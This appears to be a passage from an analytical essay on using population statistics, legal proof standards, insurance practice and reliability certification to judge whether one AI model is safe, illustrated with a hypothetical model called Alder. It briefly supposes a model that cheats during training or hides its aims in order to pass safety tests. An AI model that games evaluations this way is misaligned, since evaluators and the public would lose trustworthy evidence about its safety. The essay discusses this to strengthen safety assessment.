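The procedure ends with two predictors that are at least as accurate as before and rarely disagree by much. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the predictors end up within five percentage points of each other in 95% of cases. This takes on the order of 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 labelled examples. The number of examples doesn't depend on how many features describe each case. Jordan trained more than enough small image classifiers to apply the method to them, but nobody has 34,000 frontier models. Collecting 34,000 prompts is much easier, so a developer could use the procedure to reconcile two predictions of which inputs will make Alder fail.

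Even with enough examples, Alder could be among the 5% of cases on which the two predictors still disagree. They could also agree about Alder and both be wrong, because each correction depends on an average over a large group. Roth and Tolbert say their method does not solve the problem for individuals. It removes most of the arbitrariness in the predictions for someone who approves thousands of models, while someone who has to judge a single network gets better predictors and a reason to be suspicious when they disagree.

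Adding more classes does not eventually determine an individual's risk, as Hu (2024) shows in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Hu examines the fairness of risk scores for people, which many writers defend by saying that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for members of every group. But each person also belongs to many other groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any imperfect one there is a group made up only of the cases it gets wrong. If a certificate gives Alder a 5% risk and is calibrated across developers, the true rate might still be 20% among models with that score and Alder's architecture.

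Roth and Tolbert avoid demanding perfection by considering only classes large enough to measure. Salmon's requirement covers every possible division of a class, and they note that no one can verify such a requirement with finite data. Their restriction is reasonable, but it excludes a class containing only one model, which is the class the safety case is about.

### Denying that there is a problem

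Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the search for the right class rests on a mistake. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice of features to consider and a formula, table or computer model that turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably looked up the rate for women with her genetic mutation. Höltgen regards this as a perfectly good statement of her own risk, provided everyone understands that it depends on the method.

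A method is useful if its predictions are calibrated on the cases that matter to the user. Höltgen defines this as

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ

where the pᵢ are the predictions for a set of events, and yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not. The predictions then add up to the number of events that occur. This allows people to work out in advance how well a policy will do in total, as long as the predictions are calibrated separately for events with different stakes.

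Different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, so Höltgen recommends choosing a method that is likely to be calibrated on the set of interest, and denies that any further problem exists. A regulator that approves every model that passes the tests should use the 1% figure, because it predicts what share of the approved models will be unsafe. A company that plans to run Alder's recipe a hundred times and deploy every result without testing should use the 10% figure, and neither decision requires knowing Alder's true probability.

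This is the best answer for people who make many similar decisions, because it ties the choice of class to something they can check. It works much less well for a single decision with very high stakes. A prediction for a set that contains only Alder is calibrated only if it is exactly 0 or 1, which again requires knowing the answer. Höltgen acknowledges this difficulty when discussing the choice of a breast cancer treatment, where it would be "too big of an assumption" to expect calibration over a few grave decisions.

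In such cases, Höltgen falls back on the method's past record. Suppose a method's predictions are too high or too low by 20 percentage points on average. A sample of d past cases could make it look better than it is by chance. The share of possible samples in which the average error appears at least ε smaller than it really is can be at most

exp(−dε²/2)

The formula guarantees that with 500 past cases, at most 0.4% of samples would make the error look smaller than five points, but with ten past cases that limit rises to 89%. Few developers have released even ten models with stakes comparable to those of a new frontier model. The formula also assumes that the past cases are representative of the new one, which is hard to defend if the new model is more capable than any before it.

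Höltgen still thinks that a good record gives some reason, however small, to rely on a method in a single case. He adds that it may be sensible to be more risk-averse when the stakes are high and there are few similar decisions over which good and bad luck could even out. One way to do this is to use a range of predictions instead of a single number. If the range for Alder is 1% to 10%, a risk-averse developer with a limit of 2% would plan for 10% and would not deploy the model without further evidence.

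## Whether group statistics justify trust in a single case

Suppose everyone agrees on the class and its statistics: 99% of the runs of a recipe yield a safe model. A developer has a model from one such run and knows nothing else about it. Direct inference gives a 99% probability that the model is safe. A further question is whether that probability justifies calling the model safe or letting people use it. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about a similar question, because courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible based on a group statistic alone.

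### Proof paradoxes

In 1941 a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. The driver could not identify the bus but sued the company that operated the only bus line on that street. A plaintiff in a civil case is supposed to win if the claim is more likely true than false, yet the courts found for the company.

The case inspired an imaginary one called Blue Bus. In the version in Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, a bus causes harm, nobody sees it happen, and the Blue Bus company owns 90% of the buses in the area. It seems wrong to hold the company liable on that evidence. But if an eyewitness said it was a Blue Bus bus, a court would accept their word, even though such witnesses may well be wrong more than 10% of the time. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) sets both the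 market share and the witness's reliability at 70%, so that a court relying on either would make mistakes equally often.

Ross discusses a criminal example from the legal scholar Mike Redmayne. Of the hundred prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard, and nothing shows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, and convicting all of them would produce only one wrongful conviction. The common view is still that a court should convict none of them. Cases like these are called proof paradoxes.

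### A causal connection

Many lawyers say that what is missing is "individualised" evidence. In one of the cases that Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses to work out what this means, a taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab operates six cabs in ten. In another, two men independently shoot at a third, and a single pellet kills him. One of them, Tice, fired 95 of the 100 pellets. Thomson reconstructs, with some sympathy, the reasoning of people who would not convict Tice of murder:

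1. Jurors who declare someone guilty cause others to punish that person, so it must not be just luck if the verdict is true.
2. To rule out luck, the jurors need facts that guarantee guilt.
3. A fact does this only if it has an appropriate causal connection with guilt.
4. The proportion of pellets that Tice fired has no such connection with whose pellet killed the victim.

The jurors don't have to be certain that they have a guarantee. In a criminal case they must be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt, and in a civil case they need only think it more likely than not.

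A witness who saw a red cab would provide the right kind of connection, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also provide it, because the party would help explain the accident. Statistics can also provide this connection. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate might explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

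The 99% figure for the recipe would not qualify, because it did not make this model safe and the model's safety does not explain it. All the runs used the same recipe, so knowing why it usually works would help only if the explanation separated the safe runs from the unsafe ones. The developer would need to know something about this run, such as whether the model learned to cheat during training.

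### Whether the belief would have been different

Enoch and colleagues start from lotteries. Suppose someone holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but they have not seen the result. It seems wrong to say they know they lost. Now suppose the odds were one in a thousand, and the person has read in a newspaper that other numbers won. Allowing for misprints, the chance that the ticket won is again one in a million, but it now seems right to say they know they lost.

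The proposed difference is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. A belief that a lottery ticket lost is sensitive if it rests on the newspaper's results, because the newspaper would probably have printed the ticket's number if it had won. It is not sensitive if it rests on the odds, which would have been the same. Similarly, if another company's bus had caused the harm, an eyewitness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

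If a developer believes a model is safe only because of the training recipe's record, that belief is insensitive. If this run had produced an unsafe model, the record of the other runs would have been the same, and the developer would have been just as confident. A test of the model itself can support a sensitive belief if an unsafe model would probably have failed it.

Smith argues that sensitivity is the wrong test for whether evidence can support a verdict. Testimony can be insensitive, since a witness with a grudge might have blamed Blue Bus whatever happened, but a court unaware of the grudge can properly rely on it. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive. Suppose 100 people leave a looted shop with televisions, only one of them paid, and the police stop Joe with a television. If Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home without one, the evidence against him is sensitive,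 but it would still be wrong to convict him on that evidence.

Smith adds that a court can't tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without first deciding whether he is guilty. A developer worried about scheming has a similar problem. A model that hides its aims would also pass the test, so a pass alone can't establish that an unsafe model would have failed. The developer needs separate evidence about the test, perhaps from trying it on models trained to be unsafe.

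The legal scholar Michael Pardo defends another condition, that a verdict must not be one that could easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre doubt that this condition has the legal value Pardo sees in it. A belief based on the recipe's record would probably also fail Pardo's condition if a slightly different seed could have produced an unsafe model.

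### Whether an error would need explaining

Smith's own account relies on normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if the evidence being true and the claim false would need more explanation than both being true. If the eyewitness was wrong about the bus, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses and the bus belonged to someone else, no special explanation is needed. Smith proposes that courts should require normic support as well as a high probability.

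The recipe's record does not normically support the claim that this model is safe. If the model turned out to be unsafe, engineers would want to know what happened in the run, but the record already gives people reason to expect one unsafe model in every hundred runs.

Smith's standard would block a conviction when the only evidence against someone is that their DNA was the single match in a police database search. A coincidental match may be extremely unlikely, but it would not need a special explanation. Smith acknowledges that some courts have convicted on little more than such a match, and leaves open whether the practice or the standard should change. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, objects that if these matches fail the standard, virtually every other kind of trial evidence fails it too.

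Ordinary tests of a trained model raise a similar problem. A model that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, as calculated in an earlier section. If it does pass, that is bad luck for the evaluator and needs no special explanation. A long series of successful tests on the deployed model therefore fails Smith's standard of normic support, as the recipe's record does. The tests do meet the sensitivity standard, because a model that bad would probably have failed at least one of them. Requiring normic support would exclude some of a safety case's best evidence, which is a strong reason not to require it.

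### Why accuracy might be enough

Some critics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. If a witness is 70% reliable, about 30 of every 100 buses they identify as Blue Bus buses belong to someone else. Thomson answers that statistics may well determine how confident anyone can be in a causal link, but that the link is still what matters. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer a 70% chance of being right with a causal link to a 90% chance without one.

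Enoch and colleagues think courts should not accept more wrongful convictions in exchange for philosophically better evidence. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. System A convicts only on the better kind of evidence, while System B convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose B, and they call preferring A a kind of fetishism. That seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to AI, because people exposed to a dangerous model gain nothing from the fact that the mistake behind its release would call for an explanation.

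They still see a practical reason for courts to distrust group statistics. Suppose 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and courts will convict anyone there on that figure alone. The threat of punishment then gives people little reason to buy a ticket, because buying one barely changes their chance of being convicted. A regulator who approved models on the industry's overall record would create the same problem, since one developer's care would hardly change that record. Judging each recipe by its own record would reward developers for improving their recipes, but not for checking the model they are about to release.

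### Margins of error for one person

Psychologists have had a more technical version of this argument over predictions of violence. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide sorts violent offenders into nine categories by personal history and other characteristics. In the data used to develop it, 41 of the 116 people in the fifth category, or 35%, committed further violence. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group, and one of 3% to 91% for any individual in it. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

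They obtained both intervals from a standard formula published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927:

(θ̂ + z²/2n ± z√(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here θ̂ is the observed proportion, n is the number of people observed, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The group calculation uses n = 116, and the individual calculation keeps θ̂ at 35% but sets n to 1.

If this were valid, it would also undermine the actuarial argument for AI models. If 297 of 300 runs produced safe models, the formula would put the recipe's true share of safe models between 97.1% and 99.7%. For a single model, with n = 1, the interval would run from 20% to 100%.

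But the calculation is not valid, as Imrey and Dawid (2015) explain in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. The formula requires n to be the number of cases behind the observed proportion, and a proportion observed in one person can only be 0% or 100%, not 35%. The interval is also for the group's average risk, and changing n doesn't make it an interval for anything else.

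They add that no formula could have extracted a separate risk for each person from these data. Everyone in one population could have a 60% chance of reoffending, while in another 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If two people are picked at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, that exactly one does is 48%, and that neither does is 16%. One outcome per person therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, however many people are in the study. Distinguishing them would take repeated observations of the same people.

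Looking at one output from each of many AI models would have the same limitation. But developers can test the same model repeatedly, which is rarely possible with the behaviour that courts want to predict.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) explains when someone who has only a group's figure can apply it to one member. They must regard the members as exchangeable, meaning they know nothing that would lead them to treat one differently from another, even though the members may differ. For example, a person who knows only that 20% of students fail an exam can give each student a 20% chance of failing, but not after learning that one of them is exceptionally bright. Similarly, a developer can use the recipe's 99% until they learn something relevant about their own model, such as a strange test result.

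### Believing and permitting

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, point out that a decision-maker who has set an acceptable level of risk can decide by comparing the group's estimated rate with that level, without needing a separate risk for each individual. Some of these decisions will still turn out badly.

The same reasoning gives a rule for deploying a model. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, B the benefit of deploying a safe model, and L the loss from deploying an unsafe one, both compared with not deploying. Deployment has a positive expected value if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that

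p < B / (B + L)

If p = 1%, the developer should deploy only if the possible loss is less than 99 times the benefit. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, p must be below about 0.01%. A record of 99% is then inadequate because 99% is too low, not because the record describes a group.

The rule also allows a regulator to refuse permission on group statistics alone. Withholding a model that would have been safe is more like taking an unnecessary precaution than like convicting an innocent prisoner, which does that person a serious injustice. Enoch and colleagues note that people are much less suspicious of statistical evidence in decisions about precautions.

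The recipe's record justifies 99% confidence that this model is safe, but not the flat statement that it is. In Thomson's example, a man tells a friend to throw away five lottery tickets because he "knows" they will lose, when all he knows is that there are 100 tickets. Even if the tickets do lose, the friend can fairly complain, because the man implied that he had inside information. Users who hear that a model is safe will likewise assume that someone has checked it. A developer who has only the recipe's record should quote that record instead. Improving the record from 99% to 99.999% could justify deployment, but it would still not mean that anyone had examined the model.

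## What insurers infer about an individual risk

Insurers risk their own money on predictions from group records. A company that insures 10,000 houses against fire has to predict roughly how many will burn down, but not which ones. Someone writing a safety case for one model has to predict how that particular model will behave, so methods that work well for insurers may not work for them.

### Why a pool is predictable

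Suppose each of n companies has a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 per company, so an insurer has to charge at least that much to break even in the long run. For a single company the standard deviation is about $9,950, nearly ten times the expected loss. For the whole pool, the standard deviation of total losses as a fraction of the expected total is

relative spread = (σ/μ) × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

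where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for one company, and ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two. If losses are independent, ρ is zero and the relative spread falls as 1/√n. If ρ is positive, the spread never falls below (σ/μ)√ρ, however many policies the insurer sells.

| Policies | Relative spread, independent losses | Relative spread, correlation of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
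| 1 | 995% | 995% |
| 100 | 99% | 104% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 31% |

A one-in-100,000 chance per year of an event that hits every company at once is enough to produce a correlation of 0.001 between their losses. Even with a correlation that small, going from 10,000 policies to a million hardly makes the average loss more predictable.

The companies in the pool can have different risks. If half have an expected loss of $500 and half of $1,500, the average is still $1,000, and an insurer that charges $1,000 to a random mix of them will break even without knowing which companies are riskier. A profitable insurer may therefore know very little about its individual customers.

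Charging every customer $1,000 stops working if customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. The safer companies may decide that $1,000 is too much and leave, and the remaining ones cost the insurer $1,500 each. Insurers call this adverse selection. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, consider it a serious risk for AI agents, since two similar-looking products can have very different safeguards. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and the co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers. Adverse selection gives insurers a reason to look at individual records.

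### Weighing one record against the class

A study text from the Society of Actuaries discusses a driver who has averaged 0.60 accidents a year, in a class that averages 0.20. The driver may be worse than most, or may just have been unlucky, so the best forecast probably lies somewhere between the two figures. Actuaries use credibility theory to calculate where. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published the theory's best-known formula in 1967.

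Each driver has a true accident rate m, which nobody can observe. Across the class, m has mean μ and variance a. A driver's yearly results also vary around m by chance, with an average variance of v. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* calls a the "variance of the hypothetical means" and v the "expected value of the process variance". After n years the driver's own average is X̄, and the actuary wants the weight Z that makes ZX̄ + (1 − Z)μ the best estimate of m. Its error is

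Z(X̄ − m) + (1 − Z)(μ − m)

The first term comes from luck in the driver's record, and X̄ − m has variance v/n. The second comes from the difference between this driver and the class, and μ − m has variance a. The two are uncorrelated, because luck averages out to zero whatever the driver's true rate is. The expected squared error is therefore

Z²v/n + (1 − Z)²a

This is smallest when Zv/n = (1 − Z)a, which gives

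premium = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × class average

Z = n / (n + k), with k = v/a

k is the ratio of the variance within risks to the variance between them. It is also the number of observations at which a risk's own record gets half the weight.

Suppose the driver's record covers five years, v is 0.20 and a is 0.01. Then k is 20 and Z is 5/25, or 0.2. The forecast is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28 accidents a year. Three accidents in five years have raised the forecast 40% above the class average, though the driver's own average is three times that of the class. After 20 years at the same rate, the forecast would be 0.40.

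A new driver has no record, so n = 0, Z = 0 and the premium is the class average. A newly trained AI model is in the same position. Credibility theory takes the class as given, so the insurer still has to choose it, and as the Alder example showed, the possible classes can have very different averages. The theory also needs a value for the parameter a, which actuaries normally estimate by following many members of the class. With only one model from a recipe, nobody can measure how much models from that recipe differ.

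Past claims may also describe models that are no longer in use. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. They suggest using tests of the current system as "quasi-actuarial data" until better records exist. Each test would then count as an observation in the formula, provided the tests resemble real use.

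The number of tests a model needs depends on k. Jordan's fully trained image classifiers had an average error rate of 5.58%, with a standard deviation between networks of only 0.033 percentage points. That makes v about 0.053, a about 0.0000001 and k about 480,000. Even after 10,000 test images, a network's own score should get only about 2% of the weight. This fits Jordan's finding that high scores hardly carried over to other images. For the larger language model that Jordan fine-tuned, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, so k is at most about 580 whatever the average error rate. After a few thousand tests of one such model, its own score would get far more weight than the class average.

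The classifiers' average is such a good guide only because Jordan trained 60,000 of them. An insurer covering a new frontier model has neither a long record for that model nor a well-measured class of similar models to use instead.

### Many users of one model

Insuring many companies does not spread the risk of an unsafe model if they all use the same model. Suppose that 1% of the runs of a training recipe yield an unsafe model, and that an unsafe model costs each company using it $100,000 in the first year. An insurer that covers 10,000 companies, each using a separately trained model, can expect about 100 claims, give or take 10. An insurer that covers 10,000 companies using the same model has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, which would cost $1 billion. If each company pays an annual premium of $1,000, the insurer would need 100 years of premiums to cover that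 cost.

Both insurers have the same expected loss per policy. But losses on the second insurer's policies are perfectly correlated, so it has in effect insured a single training run. More customers would increase its possible loss without spreading its risk.

The real market is closer to the second case than the first. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has argued that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but cannot easily price a mistake by a model provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Kalinich in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* and add that a hurricane has a recognisable trigger and a scale of severity,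 whereas a model update that introduces a subtle fault may have neither. The insurer Chubb has also warned in a guide for customers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic". These warnings are about how many customers share a model, and do not depend on an assessment of any particular model.

Copies of a model don't necessarily fail together. Trout and colleagues point out that providers offer several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. They consider the risk of correlated losses low or manageable for now, but expect it to grow quickly.

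An insurer can also pool risks within a single model. A 2023 seminar presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society describes an insured AI model as "a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate". If a bank's model values 10,000 houses, its mistakes may be nearly independent given its error rate, which would make the number of mistakes predictable. But every valuation shares that error rate, so a mistaken estimate of it affects the whole portfolio. An insurer who wants to pool a model's outputs therefore has to assess that particular model.

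### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before insurers thought much about AI, and many would cover AI losses only because they don't exclude them. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" coverage. Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, had generally not priced this risk, either for a particular model or for a class of models.

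Many US insurers responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any trained system that can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion that also applies to professional liability and claims against company directors. Both exclusions apply to a whole class of systems, so a company loses cover however well its model was tested, and underwriters don't have to examine the model.

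An exclusion is therefore poor evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Leung and colleagues describe exclusions as a choice by particular insurers, since others cover many of the same risks. The insurance broker Marsh has opposed sweeping exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in cover remaining available.

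Other insurers have offered cover for AI explicitly. Performance guarantees are the oldest example. Munich Re, a company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold them since 2018 under the name aiSure. In one of its case studies, a bank wants to replace human property valuers with its own AI models. Munich Re first assesses the bank's particular model, then covers losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Munich Re's Michael Berger told the research firm Emerj that the company can't guarantee performance if a client uses a model outside its specifications.

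AIUC links insurance to certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, and outside testers must try to break the product every quarter. In August 2026 Lovable, a company whose AI agent writes software, became the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that customers of a certified product get cover through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. The assessors examine one product, including the safeguards around its model. But the standard has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a certificate is not evidence that a supplier trained its model carefully.

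Leung and colleagues used public materials to tabulate 26 AI-related insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. None covered losses that accumulate across many policyholders when a shared model fails.

### Paying for harm after it happens

Insurance can sometimes replace a lot of testing. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells AI companies that a performance guarantee can spare their customers a long trial period, because the customers will be compensated if the product underperforms. This makes sense for the bank, since money can fully compensate for the loss if a model overvalues a few houses. Munich Re describes this cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events".

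Money can't compensate for an event that kills 1,000 people, and the available cover is small compared with such a disaster. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million on current AI-specific policies, and expect virtually no private cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. They propose mutual insurers owned by AI developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and government guarantees. These would make more money available after a disaster, but a promise of payment does not make the model less likely to cause one.

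The price of insurance also would not show whether the risk was acceptable. Suppose such an event would cost $10 billion. If a model just meets the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million per year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million. But an insurer who wrongly charged for the lower risk would still have a 99.99% chance of getting through the year without a claim. Unlike car insurers, who soon discover when their prices are too low, this insurer would probably not find out until the disaster happened.

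A low policy limit also weakens the insurer's reason to investigate. With a limit of $50 million, even the higher risk costs the insurer only $5,000 a year on average, so the insurer would lose money by spending $100,000 a year to find out which risk it had taken on. The people exposed to the other $9.95 billion of damage have a much stronger reason to find out.

### Insurance as a source of safety information

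Insurers can still help before anything goes wrong by inspecting what they insure. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives than ordinary auditors, who do not pay for the losses if they approve something dangerous. Insurers also see claims from many companies and can reward the precautions that work.

Insurers have supported safety work before. US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was then a new fire hazard. In anaesthesia, malpractice insurers gave doctors access to confidential claims, and the doctors used them to develop safer practices. Insurers then offered premium reductions of 15% to 25% to those who adopted the practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues write that many people credit the claims project with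 much of this decline, though medicine was improving in other ways too.

Unlike the doctors, AI insurers have few similar cases to learn from, and Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI insurers they studied had published detailed loss records. In a companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents, they found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although none of the recorded incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. The comparison may be unfair to insurers because drift rarely makes the news, but it gives no reason to infer the main risks from what insurers choose to cover.

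Nuclear power is a better precedent for rare disasters. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual insurer. The insurers had few accidents to learn from, so they relied heavily on examining individual plants. An AI insurer could likewise rely on inspecting the model, but a safety case could cite that inspection directly.

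Insurers may also produce less information than they could. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging findings, because a report on what went wrong can become evidence in a lawsuit. Insurers also keep claims data from competitors, and they may relax their standards to win business when competition is fierce. Policyholders may take less care once someone else will pay for their losses (moral hazard).

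Evidence on whether cyber insurance has improved security is mixed, and many scholars doubt that it has. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. The difference may be partly because companies that buy insurance were already more careful.

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, policies for companies that build on foundation models should exclude losses caused by failures of those models. This is a prudent guard against correlated losses, since one fault could otherwise produce thousands of claims. But it leaves insurers little financial reason to find out whether the foundation model is safe. Premiums would mainly reflect how well each customer built and supervised its own product, so a low premium would be almost no evidence about the foundation model's safety.

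## How reliability engineers certify designs, units and programs

An aircraft can be dangerous because its design is faulty or because someone built it badly. Evidence that rules out one problem may be irrelevant to the other, so aviation regulators certify designs and individual aircraft separately.

### Certificates for a design and for one aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three main kinds of certificate under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. A type certificate covers a design. The manufacturer submits drawings, specifications, test reports, calculations and any other data inspectors would need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. A production certificate covers a manufacturer's ability to build the design, and requires a quality system to ensure that every aircraft matches it. An airworthiness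 certificate covers one aircraft. Under the federal statute reproduced by OpenJurist, the FAA issues this certificate if the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and inspection finds it in condition for safe operation.

An inspector can therefore rely on other people's finding that aircraft of a given design can fly safely, and has to check only that a particular aircraft matches the design and works properly. The checks on individual units are still substantial. The manufacturer must flight-test every aircraft, partly to establish that the pilot has the same range and degree of control as in the prototype. Most engines must run for at least five hours at their maximum continuous power.

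A manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain airworthiness certificates "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. For years the FAA let Boeing issue these certificates on its behalf, but it withdrew that permission for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began issuing them in alternate weeks. Production quality was comparable in both sets of weeks over eight months (FAA, 2026), and the FAA returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. That comparison is population-level evidence about Boeing's inspectors, but it doesn't establish that the next aircraft they approve will be sound, which is one reason to keep testing each aircraft.

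Boeing has had serious problems with both design and manufacturing. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and Fortune (2025) reports that they were later blamed on a new software system. The fault was in the design, so checking that an aircraft matched its design would not have found it. In 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a jet in midair. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes this to sloppy workmanship, which a better design might not have prevented.

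Conformity to a training recipe is much weaker evidence about a trained model than conformity to a type design is about an aircraft. Inspectors can compare an aircraft with its drawings, but no equivalent specification exists for a model's weights. A developer can confirm that a training run used the right data and settings, but two runs that pass this check can still produce models that refuse different prompts.

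### Sampling and burn-in

Some tests destroy the unit being tested. The FAA's rules exempt rocket engines from the individual test run and require their manufacturers to establish a sampling technique instead. In lot sampling, a factory tests a few units and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the results. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 flares, fires 59 chosen at random, and all 59 work. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the factory can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the batch is defective. A customer who buys one of the other 9,941 flares is relying on direct inference from the batch to that flare.

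In burn-in, the manufacturer runs every unit for a while before shipping it, so that weak units fail in the factory. This makes sense only if units that have survived for some time are less likely to fail than new ones. Semiconductors often behave this way as a group, but a falling failure rate in a group doesn't imply that any unit in it is becoming less likely to fail.

### A failure rate that falls although nothing improves

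The statistician Frank Proschan published the classic example in 1963, using the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. In the pooled data, a system seemed less likely to fail in the next hour the longer it had run since its last failure. When Proschan analysed the aeroplanes separately, each had a constant failure rate, but the rate differed from one aeroplane to another.

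Suppose half the units in a large group fail at a constant rate of 10 per 1,000 hours and the other half at a constant rate of 1 per 1,000 hours.

| Hours without a failure | Share of survivors with the high rate | Pooled failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 29% | 3.6 |
| 200 | 14% | 2.3 |
| 500 | 1% | 1.1 |

No unit has improved. The worse ones fail sooner, so the better ones make up more and more of the survivors. If λ is a unit's own constant failure rate and h(t) is the pooled rate at time t, then

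dh/dt = −Var(λ among units that have survived to time t)

A variance can't be negative, so the pooled rate never rises, and it falls whenever the survivors' failure rates differ. Proschan used a more general theorem that also covers units whose own failure rates fall over time.

In this example, a 500-hour burn-in would remove 99% of the worse units and 39% of the better ones. The survivors would be far more reliable as a group, and a buyer would also have good reason to trust any one of them, because its survival is evidence about that particular unit.

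The pooled trend could likewise mislead someone who monitors AI models. A company's models may cause fewer incidents each month because the company has withdrawn the worst ones. A model still in use could be as dangerous as it was on its first day.

### Copies share every design fault

Software failures come from faults already in the program, not from wear or manufacturing defects. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that copying a program also copies its faults, so all copies that receive the same triggering input fail together.

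In November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that an incident involving one A320-family aircraft had revealed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that many other aircraft were at risk. The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets were affected, over half the global fleet. According to Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*, the vulnerable units were flight-control computers running a particular software version.

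Shared faults also have an advantage, because one copy's experience is evidence about all the others. In a study of large IBM systems that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Someone running a single copy would probably never see a failure from any one such fault, but 10,000 copies running continuously would produce about two a year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that records from very many copies have shown some complex products to be extremely reliable. For instance, US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Such evidence is available only after many people have come to depend on the product.

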